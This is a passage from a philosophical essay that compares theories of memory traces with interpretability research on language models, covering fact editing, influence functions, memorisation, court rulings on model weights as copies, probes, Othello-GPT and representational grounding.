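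The four-unit network supports part of this argument, because nobody could work out from its weights which scenes had shaped them. But events that share every weight can still contribute differently to what the network retrieves. If Monday had never happened, the cue "smiling, no hat" would still have brought back Tuesday's scene, because the weights for *a* alone give the last two units totals of +2 and −2. If Tuesday had never happened, both totals would have been 0 and the network could not have completed the scene. So retrieving Tuesday's scene depends on Tuesday and not on Monday. Bernecker requires this sort of dependence, in which someone who remembers an event would not represent it now if she had not represented it then.

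Repetition makes Robins's argument much harder to answer. Suppose Tuesday's scene happened again on Wednesday in exactly the same way. If it had happened on only one of those days, the cue would still have worked, so the retrieval does not depend on either day in particular. Her conclusion therefore seems right for events that are alike in every feature the network records, and it may be right for many that are nearly alike. But it does not follow just from the events sharing connections.

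Robins also considers the reply that a distributed trace is a disposition to represent a particular event. She answers that its supporters have not explained how the disposition relates to the pattern in the network. We can explain this for the four-unit network, but doing so doesn't remove her worry. The network is disposed to complete *a* because of two weights. It would have the same disposition if it had stored −*a* and *b* and never encountered *a*, so only the history of the weights distinguishes the two cases.

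Some philosophers accept that many events can shape one trace. According to Michaelian and Robins, problems of this kind led first to updated causal theories and then to theories that don't require a causal link to the remembered event, such as Michaelian's simulation theory. Langland-Hassan thinks of traces as reusable props. He wants to keep the causal link but rejects Martin and Deutscher's condition that the remembered event must have produced the trace. On his view, remembering also draws on cues and other information, so the causal link could run through any part of the process.

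On a view like this, the cue matters as much as the weights. Suppose Ann starts from "smiling, no hat" because she knows she borrowed Ben's hat on Tuesday. The cue then links her recollection to Tuesday, however much Monday shaped the weights. This is a reasonable way to save the causal theory, but the theory must then also explain how Ann knows about the hat. If a friend told her, it is unclear how much of her recollection counts as remembering.

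### Finding and changing a fact

Large networks also learn by adding up many small changes. *Getty Images (US) Inc & Ors v Stability AI Limited* (2025), a copyright judgment from the High Court of Justice in London, quotes a technical primer that both sides agreed on. According to the primer, training works through the data in small batches. For each item in a batch, the program calculates which change to the weights would most reduce the network's error on that item, then adds up the results and adjusts the weights once. The changes calculated for different items can conflict, so a single item has only a limited effect. The weights change most consistently where the changes calculated for many items are similar.

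Early work on language models asked where a fact was in the weights, rather than which text had put it there. In *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (2022), Meng, Bau and colleagues gave a model prompts such as "The Space Needle is in downtown", which it completed with "Seattle". They proceeded in three steps:

1. They ran the model normally and recorded its activations.
2. They ran it again with noise added to the words "Space Needle", so that it no longer gave the right answer.
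3. They restored activations from the first run, a few at a time, to see which ones brought "Seattle" back.

Restoring activations in the middle layers, at the last part of the landmark's name, had a particularly large effect. Meng and colleagues concluded that weights in those layers stored the fact. To change it, they treated a table of weights *W* as a store that turns a pattern *k* for the landmark into a pattern *v* for facts about it, so that *Wk* ≈ *v*. They then changed *W* slightly so that *k* led to a different *v*, such as one for Paris. The amount added to each weight was a product of two numbers, much like the weights for one of Ben's scenes. The model now gave the new answer to reworded questions too, and its answers about most other facts stayed the same.

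If the first experiment had found where the model kept a fact, edits should work best in the same layers. Hase, Bansal and colleagues tested this in *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (2023) and found almost no relation between where the experiment located a fact and where edits worked best. They could often change a fact by editing layers where restoring activations had done little. A successful edit therefore shows that certain weights can control an answer, but not that they held the old answer, because the edit might have added a stronger association that overrides it.

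### From an answer back to the training texts

To find out which texts a fact came from, researchers would ideally train the model again without each text in turn. For a large model this would cost far too much, so they estimate the result with influence functions, a method from statistics that Koh and Liang applied to neural networks in *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions* (2017). Let θ be the trained weights, *L*(*z*) the network's error on a training item *z*, and *f* a measure of its output, such as the log probability of "Seattle". If training had given *z* slightly more emphasis, *f* would have changed in proportion to

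−∇*f*(θ)ᵀ *H*⁻¹ ∇*L*(*z*, θ).

The last term measures how the error on *z* changes with each weight, and so the direction in which training on *z* moves the weights. *H* measures how sharply the total error curves around the trained weights. Its inverse accounts for the rest of the data, which constrain some combinations of weights more than others. The first term measures how the output changes with the weights.

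Grosse, Bae and colleagues used an approximation of this formula on models with up to 52 billion parameters (weights and similar trained numbers) in *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions* (2023). They found that a typical answer did not come from a handful of texts. In the larger models, influential texts were more likely to share a theme with the answer than its exact wording. But a text lost nearly all its influence if its key phrases came in the reverse order.

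A language model's knowledge of a fact seems to come from a more specific set of training documents than its skill at arithmetic does, though even a fact rarely comes from just one document. In *Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2024), Ruis, Mozes and colleagues estimated the influence of five million documents on two models' answers. For factual questions, the influential documents mostly differed from one question to the next, and they often contained the answer. For mathematical problems of the same type, many of the same documents were influential each time, and these usually showed a method rather than the answer.

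The passages that most influence a model's answer can also differ from those that state the fact. Chang, Rajagopal and colleagues reported in *Scalable Influence and Fact Tracing for Large Language Model Pretraining* (2024) that an ordinary keyword search was better than their influence method at finding passages that stated a fact, but worse at finding passages that changed the model's answer when it trained on them a little more. So a passage can help to produce "Seattle" without saying where the Space Needle is. This is the problem of picking the right link in a causal chain, but with thousands of chains. A causal theory of content would need some further reason to say that the answer is about the landmark and not about everything else that made "Seattle" more likely.

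Bae and colleagues showed in *If Influence Functions are the Answer, Then What is the Question?* (2022) that, for deep networks, these estimates often predict poorly the effect of retraining without an item. They are closer to the effect of adjusting the finished network to remove the item's influence while keeping the network's other outputs nearly fixed. The estimates therefore measure how sensitive the network is to an item now, whereas the causal theory of memory traces concerns what the item actually did.

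### How much text stays in the weights

In *How much do language models memorize?* (2025), Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues measured how much information language models can store. They trained models on random strings, which contain no patterns to learn, so a model could predict them better than chance only by storing information about them. As they added more strings, the total amount stored levelled off at about 3.6 bits per parameter. Models trained on ordinary text stored details of particular texts until they approached this limit. With still more text, they stored less about each one and relied more on general patterns.

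At that rate, a model with 70 billion parameters could store about 250 billion bits. Meta trained its model Llama 3.1 70B on roughly 15 trillion tokens (words or parts of words), which would leave about one-sixtieth of a bit for each. But this average is a very poor guide to how much of any one text a model has memorised. In *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models* (2025), Cooper and colleagues found that Llama 3.1 70B had memorised a few famous books almost completely, including *Nineteen Eighty-Four*, but little of most others. In *Extracting books from production language models* (2026), Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues recovered about 77% of the first Harry Potter book, nearly word for word, from Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro.

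Researchers think the main reason for such memorisation is that a text occurs many times in the training data. This is a problem for anyone looking for traces of single training items, because the texts a model recites best are often those for which no single item was necessary. A famous passage may be on thousands of web pages, and the model would probably recite it just as well if any one of them were left out, much as the four-unit network could do without either Tuesday or Wednesday. When a text occurs only once, its effect is easier to attribute to that one item, but the model usually can't recite the text.

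Memorised text may depend on somewhat different weights from general skill. In *From Memorization to Reasoning in the Spectrum of Loss Curvature* (2025), Merullo and colleagues divided a model's weights into components that matter for many inputs and components that matter for few. Removing the latter greatly reduced recitation and left much of the model's reasoning intact, but worsened arithmetic and recall of facts.

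Ghosal, Maini and Raghunathan went further in *Memorization Sinks* (2025) by designing a network to keep memorised texts apart. During training, each repeated text switched on its own set of units, which came to hold much of what was specific to that text. Switching those units off afterwards made the network less able to recite the text, with little harm to its general ability. This comes close to one trace for each text, but only because the designers assigned units to each text. All the repetitions of a text share the same units, so nobody could tell one occurrence from another.

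### Do the weights contain a copy?

In November 2025, two courts had to decide whether weights that look nothing like a work can contain a copy of it. GEMA, a German society that manages music rights, had sued two OpenAI companies over nine song lyrics. Munich's regional court ruled mostly in GEMA's favour on 11 November (LG München I, *Unzulässige Vervielfältigung durch Memorisierung von Werken im und durch KI-Sprachmodell*, 2025). OpenAI did not dispute that the lyrics were in its training data. GEMA's lawyers had turned off web search and asked OpenAI's chatbot simple questions, such as what a particular song's lyrics were. The answers contained changes, but the lyrics were clearly recognisable, and the court thought they were too long and complex for the match to be a coincidence.

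Under German law, a copy is any physical fixing of a work that lets people perceive it, directly or with technical help. The court held that a model meets this test if training has enabled it to generate likely sequences of words that recognisably reproduce the lyrics. GEMA did not have to point to a separate set of data inside the model. The court compared the weights with a type of JPEG image file in which the information is scattered, and with MP3 files, which count as copies of music even though compression has removed part of the sound. It did not decide how memorisation works. OpenAI said that its weights only reflected patterns learned from the training data as a whole, but the court considered this irrelevant if the lyrics could be reproduced.

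OpenAI also argued that users can provoke a model into producing lyrics. As an example, it gave the chatbot a riddle with 13 small questions whose answers together made up lines from two of the songs. The court thought this supported GEMA, because the questions GEMA's lawyers had asked were nothing like the riddle. The riddle supplied the words of the songs, much as a friend told Martin and Deutscher's hypnotised woman the details of the party. GEMA's lawyers gave the chatbot little more than a title, so the rest had to come from the model.

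In London, Getty Images had sued Stability AI over Stable Diffusion, a model that generates pictures. Getty dropped its claim about training because there was no evidence that it had taken place in the United Kingdom. It still claimed that the model was an "infringing copy" that Stability had brought into the country. Getty argued that training the model involved copying its photographs, so making the weights would have infringed its copyright if Stability had done so in the United Kingdom, and that this was enough to make the model an infringing copy. It did not say that the weights stored any of its photographs.

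On 4 November the judge, Joanna Smith, rejected this. In an earlier case, a court had held that a memory chip is an infringing copy even if it contains a copied work for only a fraction of a second. According to Adde's (2026) summary of the London test in *Getty Images v Stability AI*, an object that has never consisted of, stored or contained a copy is not an infringing copy. The judge described the weights as "purely the product of the patterns and features which they have learnt" (quoted by the law firm Wiggin, 2025).

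According to the evidence, one dataset used in training took up about 220 terabytes, some 64,000 times as much as the 3.44 gigabytes of weights. The weights therefore could not hold all the pictures, but they could have held some. The High Court of Justice also recorded that the experts agreed Stable Diffusion can produce pictures almost identical to ones it trained on. Carlini and colleagues had recovered about a hundred such pictures in *Extracting Training Data from Diffusion Models* (2023). However, there was no evidence that the model had memorised any of Getty's pictures.

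Although the two courts reached different results, neither required the weights to resemble the work, and neither thought it enough that the work had changed them. The Munich court accepted that a model may take general information from lyrics, such as rules of syntax and common expressions, without copying them. In its view, learning became copying when the lyrics could be recovered. The London court required a stored copy but did not have to decide whether a recoverable picture would be one, because Getty had not claimed that any of its pictures was recoverable. The two rulings are compatible if the London judge meant only that these weights did not store Getty's pictures, but if she meant that weights can never store a work, her view is hard to reconcile with the experts' evidence about memorised pictures.

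The Munich test has a causal condition, that the lyrics were in the training data, and a functional one, that the weights can reproduce them. The court did not need to know which web page the model had learned the lyrics from, because a lyric is the same work wherever it appears. But a theory of episodic memory has to account for which event a memory comes from, since two identical dinners with Ben are still two events. The ruling therefore supports the idea that weights can hold the content of a text, but it doesn't help with Robins's problem of determining which occurrence of the text that content came from.

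Higher courts may change both tests. The German case is pending at the Higher Regional Court in Munich, according to Hogan Lovells' *GEMA v. OpenAI (Regional Court Munich I)*. In London, the judge gave Getty permission to appeal on 16 December 2025 (High Court of Justice, *Getty Images (US), Inc & Ors v Stability AI Ltd*, 2025). She wrote that reasonable lawyers might disagree about the meaning of "infringing copy" and that no court had previously considered how the term applies to an AI model. That appeal is also pending, according to Hogan Lovells' *Getty Images (US) Inc v. Stability AI Ltd (High Court)*.

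## What has been found inside trained networks

While a network processes the word "Paris", researchers can record all of its activations and change any of them. They have used this access to look for three kinds of evidence:

- Correlation: a researcher can calculate a property, such as a city's latitude, from the activations.
- Structural correspondence: relations among activation patterns mirror relations among the things they stand for.
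- Causal use: changing the activations changes what the network does next, in the way the property would predict.

Finding one of these doesn't guarantee the others.

### Reading latitude from activations

Gurnee and Tegmark (2023), in *Language Models Represent Space and Time*, looked for maps and timelines in Llama 2, a family of language models from Meta. They gave the models the names of 39,585 places and recorded the activations at the end of each name. With *n* names and *d* activations, the recordings form a table *A* with *n* rows and *d* columns. The true latitudes and longitudes form a table *Y* with *n* rows and two columns. Training a linear probe means finding the table of probe weights *W* that makes this sum as small as possible:

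‖*Y* − *AW*‖² + λ‖*W*‖².

The first term is the probe's total squared error. The second penalises large weights, so that the probe relies less on accidents of the training names. Researchers then score the probe on names it has not seen:

*R*² = 1 − (the probe's squared error) / (the squared error of always guessing the average).

A score of 1 is perfect, and 0 is no better than guessing the average. Gurnee and Tegmark also used a "proximity error", because a 500-kilometre error matters more on the American East Coast than in Siberia. A place's proximity error is the share of places whose predicted positions are closer to its true location than its own predicted position is. Random predictions would give 0.5. The table shows results for the largest model, including those for smaller areas and for dates.

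| What the probe predicts | *R*² | Proximity error | Proximity error when training leaves out a whole block |
|---|---|---|---|
| Places in the world (block: a country) | 0.911 | 0.071 | 0.164 |
| Places in the United States (a state) | 0.864 | 0.121 | 0.188 |
| Places in New York City (a borough) | 0.359 | 0.262 | 0.433 |
| Deaths of historical figures (a century) | 0.835 | 0.115 | 0.119 |
| Songs, films and books (a decade) | 0.885 | 0.105 | 0.122 |
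| News headlines (a year) | 0.746 | 0.182 | 0.200 |

More flexible, nonlinear probes did little better, scoring 0.926 for the world. Berdnikov and Liokumovich (2026) later found a spherical map, of the night sky, in *Sky sphere representation in language models*. They tested models with around 100 billion parameters and could read the positions of objects in the sky from most of them. The median error was as low as 12–21°, compared with typically 90° for random guesses on a sphere. Like the results in the table, this shows that the activations carry the information, but not that the models use it.

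### Who supplied the map?

A critic of traces could object that the researchers had to know where Paris is before they could train a probe to read its location from the network. This is the recognition regress applied to machines. The researchers had to supply the labels, just as the host at the party had to know already who left which tennis ball. Perhaps the content is in the reader and the network contains only numbers.

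Gurnee and Tegmark explain how this could happen with their own probes. Suppose the network just has one activation for each country, which is 1 for places in that country and 0 for all others. A probe could multiply the activation for France by 46, the one for Japan by 36 and the one for Brazil by −10. It would then place every French town near 46° north and score rather well. But the information that France is north of Japan would come from the labels, not the activations.

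The last column of the table shows the results of a test of this possibility. When Gurnee and Tegmark left a whole country out of the probe's training data, the probe did worse on places there, but still much better than chance. It tended to get their relative positions right but their coordinates wrong. Gurnee and Tegmark consider this weak evidence that the model has its own map and that the probe learns to convert the model's coordinates into ours. They admit that the model might instead have features for regions that cross national borders.

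John Hewitt and Percy Liang proposed a more general check in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (2019). Others had compared probes to thermometers, but they compared them to craftspeople, whose results depend on their skill as well as their materials. To measure the skill, they gave probes a control task with random labels. If the real task is to tell nouns from verbs, for instance, each word in the control task gets a random part of speech, and the probe can only memorise which word has which. They defined

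selectivity = accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the control task.

High selectivity suggests that the activations carry the property. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) explains that when selectivity is low, we cannot tell whether the probe has found the property or something irrelevant.

Control tasks have their own weakness. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) questions the assumption that only the probe can be responsible for success on random labels. Activations usually reveal which word a network is processing, so a probe that has memorised a random label for each word still depends on the network to identify the word. One probe in the paper scored 74.48% on random parts of speech, only 19.8 points less than on the real ones, although other tests suggested that it was the most selective probe.

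Control tasks can also miss the problem with the countries. *Do Language Models Know the Way to Rome?* (2021) made control tasks for geography by shuffling the correct answers. If we shuffled latitudes among individual places, towns in one country would no longer have similar latitudes. The probe would then fail on the shuffled data, and a network with only country features would pass the check. To detect the problem, we would have to shuffle latitudes among whole countries, because country features alone would then let a probe learn the false map as well as the true one. Control tasks can show that a probe has not simply memorised its answers, but what else they rule out depends on the choice of control.

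### Editing a game board

Interventions answer the labelling objection better. *Emergent World Representations* (Li, Hopkins and colleagues, 2022) describes a small network, Othello-GPT, trained on 20 million randomly generated games of Othello. In this game, two players place black and white discs on a 64-square board, and each move must trap at least one of the opponent's discs, which then changes colour. The network received only lists of moves such as "E3, D6", never the rules or the board, but its top prediction for the next move was illegal only 0.01% of the time. Memorising games cannot explain this, because the error rate was only 0.02% when the researchers chose one of the four possible opening moves and removed every game that began with it from the training data.

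Nonlinear probes could read the state of each square (black, white or empty) with an error rate of 1.7% at the best layer, compared with about 25% for an untrained network. The researchers then changed the activations until the probe's output showed a board with one square different. They repeated this in the following layers, which would otherwise have drawn on unedited activations. They compared the network's predictions with the legal moves on the edited board, counting illegal moves it predicted and legal moves it missed. The predictions averaged 0.12 errors per position, compared with 2.68 without the edit. The edits worked even for boards that no legal game could produce.

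The later layers of Othello-GPT are the consumers of these activations, and they have no access to the researchers' labels. If edits based on the labels change the predicted moves in the way the labels imply, the labels must match something those layers respond to.

Linear probes did badly at first, with error rates above 20%. Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, found the reason. They replaced "black" and "white" with "mine" and "yours", where "mine" means the discs of the player about to move. The accuracy of their linear probes rose from about 75% to 99.6%. To see why, let *m* be +1 for one of my discs and −1 for one of yours, and let *p* be +1 when it is Black's turn and −1 when it is White's. A disc's colour, with +1 for black, is then

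*c* = *m* × *p*.

No weighted sum of *m* and *p* gives this product, so a linear probe cannot compute the colour even if the network has separate directions for *m* and *p*.

This result also counts against the labelling objection. Anyone who knows whose turn it is can translate one set of labels into the other, so if the labels supplied all the content, both sets should have worked equally well. They did not, and the researchers had to discover which set fitted the network. Editing also became simpler, because adding a multiple of the "mine" direction to the activations could change who owned a disc. These edits left an average of 0.10 errors, compared with 2.72 without them.

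Othello-GPT's internal board only partly explains how it predicts moves. Nanda and colleagues found that towards the end of a game, the correct moves often appear in an earlier layer than the correct board. The network apparently has shortcuts for positions with few empty squares, although editing the internal board still changes the predicted moves there. In *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, Yuan and Søgaard (2025) repeated the study with seven language models. All seven learned the layout of the board, and their features were very similar.

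### Features that nobody specified in advance

Researchers can also look for features without choosing a property first. The usual tool is a sparse autoencoder, a second network that rebuilds a list of activations *x* from a large dictionary of directions *D*, using only a few directions at a time. Training makes this sum as small as possible:

‖*x* − *D* · ReLU(*Ex*)‖² + λ × (the number of directions in use).

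Here *E* is a table of weights that determines how strongly to use each direction, and ReLU turns negative numbers into 0. A researcher then looks at which inputs activate each direction and names it.

In 2024 Anthropic used this method to extract millions of features from its model Claude 3 Sonnet. One feature responded to mentions of the Golden Gate Bridge in several languages and to pictures of it. When researchers held this feature at ten times its normal maximum, the model wrote that it was the bridge. The researchers labelled the feature after finding it, and the intervention showed that it affects what the model writes. But a single feature has no structural correspondence with anything, and works more like a name.

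Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024), in *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, used sparse autoencoders to find features with more structure. They grouped dictionary directions that pointed in similar ways, then rebuilt the activations from one group at a time. In GPT-2, an early language model from OpenAI, the days of the week formed a circle in calendar order. So did the months, and the years of the twentieth century also lay in order. Ignoring rotation and direction, seven points can be arranged around a circle in 7!/14 = 360 orders, and twelve points in nearly 20 million. Chance is therefore a very unlikely explanation for the order of the months, even though the researchers examined many groups. The autoencoder also had no labels showing which month follows which. We can tell which point on the weekday circle is Monday because the word "Monday" produces it,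 even though 14 rotations and reflections map the circle onto itself.

The order seems to come from the text. Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues (2026), in *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations*, observed that how often two months appear near each other depends mainly on how far apart they are in the year. They proved that a simple model trained on such pairs of words will then give month number *m* coordinates proportional to

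(cos(2π*m*/12), sin(2π*m*/12)),

together with further coordinates that vary faster over the year. The first two make a circle. The researchers found these circles in simple word models trained on Wikipedia, as well as in large language models. The circles even survived when they removed every sentence that mentioned two months, because many other words also vary with the season. The same theory explains why linear probes can read coordinates and dates.

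So a structural correspondence can appear in a network that has never needed to calculate with it. Engels and colleagues did find evidence that two larger models, Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B, use the circles to calculate. Intervening on the circles changed the models' answers when they worked out what day or month it would be after a certain interval. But a model can also have such a circle and calculate the answer another way, according to work by Feucht and colleagues cited in *Spokes, not a Ring* (Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim, 2026).

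### A ring or seven points?

Engels and colleagues found some evidence that a point halfway between Monday and Tuesday on the circle stands for Monday night, since phrases such as "early morning" moved a day's activations towards the previous day. Gupta and colleagues tested the idea in Llama 3.1 8B by pushing the activations around the circle in equal steps at an early layer. The steps changed the later layers little near each day but a lot between days, as we would expect of seven separate states rather than a continuous ring.

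Clock times moved the activations by no more than 6.3°, while neighbouring days were 44–60° apart. Irrelevant phrases such as "very rainy" moved them about as far as clock times did. The researchers also had the model predict the hour that completes sentences such as "The train leaves on Wednesday at around". Pushing the activations halfway to the next day changed the predicted hour by less than 0.02. An equally large push in a direction outside the circle, one that separated early from late times, changed it by one to two hours. When a sentence left the day uncertain between two, as in "Usually on Monday, sometimes on Tuesday, her flight leaves", the activations moved towards the centre of the circle rather than along it.

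In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* (2026), by contrast, pushing activations along curves for colour and temperature changed a model's descriptions smoothly. This is compatible with the earlier findings, because colours and temperatures have intermediate values and days of the week do not. Gupta and colleagues add that the effects of pushes at a late layer can look smooth because little of the network is left to respond to them.

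Seven separate states can still have a structural correspondence with the week, since the definition requires only that neighbouring states stand for neighbouring days. The new results are evidence against treating every point on a curve researchers drew through the data as a state that represents something.

### A curve that counts characters

The best evidence that a network uses a structural correspondence comes from a less familiar task, placing line breaks. As we saw, Claude Sonnet 4.5 could do this without having the line length in a form it could report. In *When Models Manipulate Manifolds*, Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues (2026) worked out how a smaller model, Claude 3.5 Haiku, does it. The model receives text as a series of numbered chunks, without their lengths in characters. To decide whether the next word will fit, it has to count the characters so far on the current line and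 compare the total with the width of earlier lines.

The researchers averaged the model's activations for each count from 1 to 150. The averages lay along a curve that twists through about six dimensions. This curve is a feature manifold, a smooth shape in activation space whose points stand for different values of a property. Modell and colleagues had developed a theory of feature manifolds in 2025, in which the angles between activation patterns reflect how close the values are. They found rippled curves for colours, dates and years.

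For counting, a curve is a good compromise. On a straight line, 150 counts would either be too close together to distinguish or need an enormous range of activations, and giving every count its own dimension would use up too much space. Line widths lie on a similar curve. The model compares the two with attention heads, components that let one position in a text draw on earlier ones. In a simplified version with circles, suppose that count *i* is at angle *i*θ and width *k* is at angle *k*θ. A head rotates the counts forward by *e* steps, and the match between the two is then

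cos((*k* − *i* − *e*)θ).

This is greatest when *k* − *i* = *e*, that is, when exactly *e* characters remain. Several heads with different values of *e* together give a precise estimate, which the model then combines with the length of the word it is about to write.

One rotation works for every line width only because the counts and widths lie along their curves in the same order. If the counts lay at random positions, each might still be easy to recognise, but no single rotation would line them all up with the right widths. The mechanism therefore seems to meet Artiga's requirement that a system use the relations among its states, not just the states themselves.

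Interventions confirmed that the curve affects the model's line breaks. Deleting those six dimensions made the model much worse at predicting line breaks but hardly affected its other predictions. Replacing the activations with the average for a different count changed whether the model started a new line.

The study also shows how a probe can mislead. A linear probe predicted the count with an *R*² of 0.985, although the counts don't lie along a straight line. The researchers first made little progress with probes and interventions alone because they were looking for the wrong quantities. They succeeded only after methods that don't need labels revealed ten features, each active for a certain range of counts, much as place cells are active in certain areas. But these features divide one curve into pieces, and Gurnee and colleagues warn that such lists of features can make a simple mechanism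 look complicated. The same could be true of other lists, such as the one that includes the Golden Gate Bridge.

The model can also miscount. In some computer files, the symbols "@@" mark where a new count should begin. When the researchers inserted them into ordinary prose, attention heads that normally attend to the last line break also attended to the symbols, and the model no longer predicted the line break correctly. Most other character pairs they tried had only a moderate effect. If the function of these activations is to track the length of the line, this looks like misrepresentation, and it happens whether or not a researcher has labelled the curve.

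### Do different networks agree?

If networks trained by different people on different data arrange items in the same way, no single researcher's labels can explain the similarity. In 2024 Huh and colleagues proposed the Platonic Representation Hypothesis, which *Brain-Language Model Alignment* (2025) describes as the idea that increasingly capable models approach a shared representation of the world's underlying structure. Huh and colleagues tested this by checking whether different models place the same items close together.

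One such measure finds each item's *k* nearest neighbours in both networks and calculates the share of neighbours that the two networks have in common. For 1,000 items and *k* = 10, unrelated networks would share about 1% by chance. Other measures compare all the pairwise similarities at once, much as Shepard and Chipman compared two sets of judgements about the shapes of American states.

Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, showed that these scores tend to rise with the size of the networks, even if the networks have nothing in common. They corrected for this by comparing each score with the scores they got after shuffling the items. The apparent similarity in overall arrangement then largely disappeared. There was still similarity in which items were neighbours, even between a network trained on images and one trained on text, but not in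 how far apart the neighbours were.

Two later papers dispute part of this. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026) argues that different networks also share relations across the whole arrangement, and that the similarity weakens mainly when a measure requires distances to match. In *From Plato to Aristotle*, Shi, Han and colleagues (2026) suggest that the correction itself may have made the overall similarity disappear. Researchers often compare many pairs of layers and keep the highest score, and correcting that maximum can remove the trend. Shi, Han and colleagues consider the question open.

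Two networks correspond structurally if they agree about which items are neighbours. But networks trained on similar text could agree because of the text, as Karkada and colleagues' theory would predict. The agreement between image and text networks is harder to explain this way.

### Good predictions from a bad map

A network can also do well without a coherent picture of its subject. In *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (2024), Vafa and colleagues trained networks on directions for taxi rides in Manhattan. The networks almost always proposed legal turns, and probes could usually read the taxi's current location from their activations. By the tests researchers had used for Othello-GPT's board, the networks seemed to have learned the map.

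Vafa and colleagues used a stricter test. If two routes end at the same junction, the same onward journeys are possible after either, so a network with a coherent map should treat the two routes alike. The networks they tested often did not. When the researchers reconstructed the map implied by the networks' directions, it contained many streets that do not exist, and the networks did much worse when they had to handle detours. An Othello network trained on random games did well on this kind of test, while one trained on championship games did badly. Whether a network learns a coherent structure therefore seems to depend partly on how varied its training data is.

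*Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning* (Kumar et al., 2025) suggests that ordinary training tends to produce "fractured entangled" representations. A representation is fractured when the network handles one regularity in several unconnected places, and entangled when behaviours that should be independent interfere with each other. The evidence comes from small networks that each draw a single picture. Networks found through a long, open-ended search had much tidier internal parts than networks trained in the ordinary way to draw the same picture.

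It is unclear how far this applies to language models. Claude 3.5 Haiku spreads its counting over many attention heads, but their outputs add up to a single curve, so the count is distributed but not fractured. Othello-GPT is a more mixed case, because it seems to find legal moves both through its representation of the board and through shortcuts that bypass it. When a network has several routes to the same answer, a successful edit to the representation shows that at least one route uses it, but the others may not.

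## Whether those features are about the world

Gurnee and Tegmark found a layout of places in Llama 2's activations. When the model processes the word "Paris", its activations lie at a point in this layout that a probe can convert into roughly 49° north and 2° east. The layout might be about cities. It might instead be about words, such as "Paris" and the words that tend to occur near it, since Karkada and colleagues' theory suggests that patterns in text are enough to produce coordinates like these. Or it might be about nothing until a person reads the probe's output as a position on a map.

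### An octopus on the telegraph line

In 2020 Emily Bender and Alexander Koller published the best-known argument that a model trained only on text cannot connect words to the things they refer to. Williams (2025) retells their thought experiment in *Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content in Large Language Models*. Two English speakers on separate desert islands send each other telegraph messages through an undersea cable. An octopus that is good at statistics taps the cable and learns which signals tend to follow which. Then it cuts the cable and answers one of the islanders itself. Its messages about coconuts may be sensible, but it has no experience of coconuts and no way to connect the signal with the fruit.

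Bender and Koller asked whether such a model understands language, but Williams points out that the same problem arises for its internal states. A critic of memory traces such as Tallis could say that the islander supplies the meaning of the octopus's messages, and that researchers likewise supply the meaning of the city layout. Coelho Mollo and Millière (2023) describe this intuition in *The Vector Grounding Problem* and argue against it. When they summarised their position on a philosophy blog in 2026, a reader, Wolfgang Stegemann, defended the intuition. He wrote that meaning enters a model from outside, through the people who write the training text, set the training targets and interpret the outputs. He added that a thermometer correlates with temperature without understanding it.

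But Stegemann's list combines writers and trainers, who shape the model before anyone uses it, with interpreters, who come afterwards. Suppose a teacher gave Ann all her beliefs about Paris and marked all her geography tests. Those beliefs would still be about Paris even if the teacher forgot her. So the fact that people helped to produce the layout doesn't show that it needs an interpreter now. The point about the thermometer is true, but Coelho Mollo and Millière don't claim that language models understand anything. The critic can still deny that any causal process amounts to aboutness, but that objection applies equally to brains.

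### Harding's three criteria

Harding (2023), in *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing*, proposed three criteria for saying that a pattern of activations represents a property:

1. Information: the activations carry information about the property.
2. Use: the system uses that information to perform a particular task.
3. Misrepresentation: the activations could, at least in principle, misrepresent the property for some input.

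The city layout easily meets the first. In Yetman (2025), in *Representation in large language models*, the information that *Y* carries about *X* is

*I*(*X*, *Y*) = *H*(*X*) − *H*(*X*|*Y*),

where *H*(*X*) is the uncertainty about *X*, and *H*(*X*|*Y*) is the uncertainty that remains once we know *Y*. Suppose half the places on a list are north of a certain line, and the activations allow us to sort places on either side correctly 90% of the time. The uncertainty falls from 1 bit to about 0.47, so the activations carry about 0.53 bits. But Yetman accepts any amount above zero, and even spelling carries a little information about latitude, since few Norwegian towns have names ending in "-ville".

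Williams describes an experiment by Chen and colleagues (2023), who trained probes to read city coordinates from two language models, DeBERTa-v2 and GPT-Neo. They then pushed the activations for a city towards or away from the point that the probe associated with its true position, and had the models complete sentences of the form "[city] is located in the country of". Pushing the activations away made the models much worse at naming the country, and pushing them closer made the models slightly better. Almost any disturbance might make a model worse, but few would make it better, so the small improvement suggests that these two models use their layouts of cities to name countries.

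Suppose a text is about Paris, Texas, but the activations lie at the point for the French capital, and the model then writes that the town is in France. One natural description is that the layout has misrepresented the town's location. Another is that the layout represents where texts *usually* locate something called "Paris", in which case the activations were correct and the mistake came later. Researchers cannot use Harding's criteria to decide between these descriptions, because they have to choose the property and the task before applying the criteria.

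Yetman drops the third criterion. On Yetman's account, a state represents something if it carries information that the system can exploit, exploiting that information enables robust behaviour related to the thing represented, and the state plays a part in the mechanism behind that behaviour. Robust behaviour withstands small changes in conditions. Yetman also doesn't tie representation to a single task, because a person can use a map of Toronto to get from any part of the city to any other. By this standard, the city layout should help a model compare distances or say which of two cities is further north, as well as name countries.

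Yetman argues against the third criterion that accuracy doesn't explain success by itself. A driver in Toronto who stays on the highways will do well with a map that is wrong about everything else, and a driver who reads a perfect map the wrong way round will keep getting lost. That is true, but it doesn't show that a state could represent something without being able to get it wrong, and the highway driver's map does get most of Toronto wrong.

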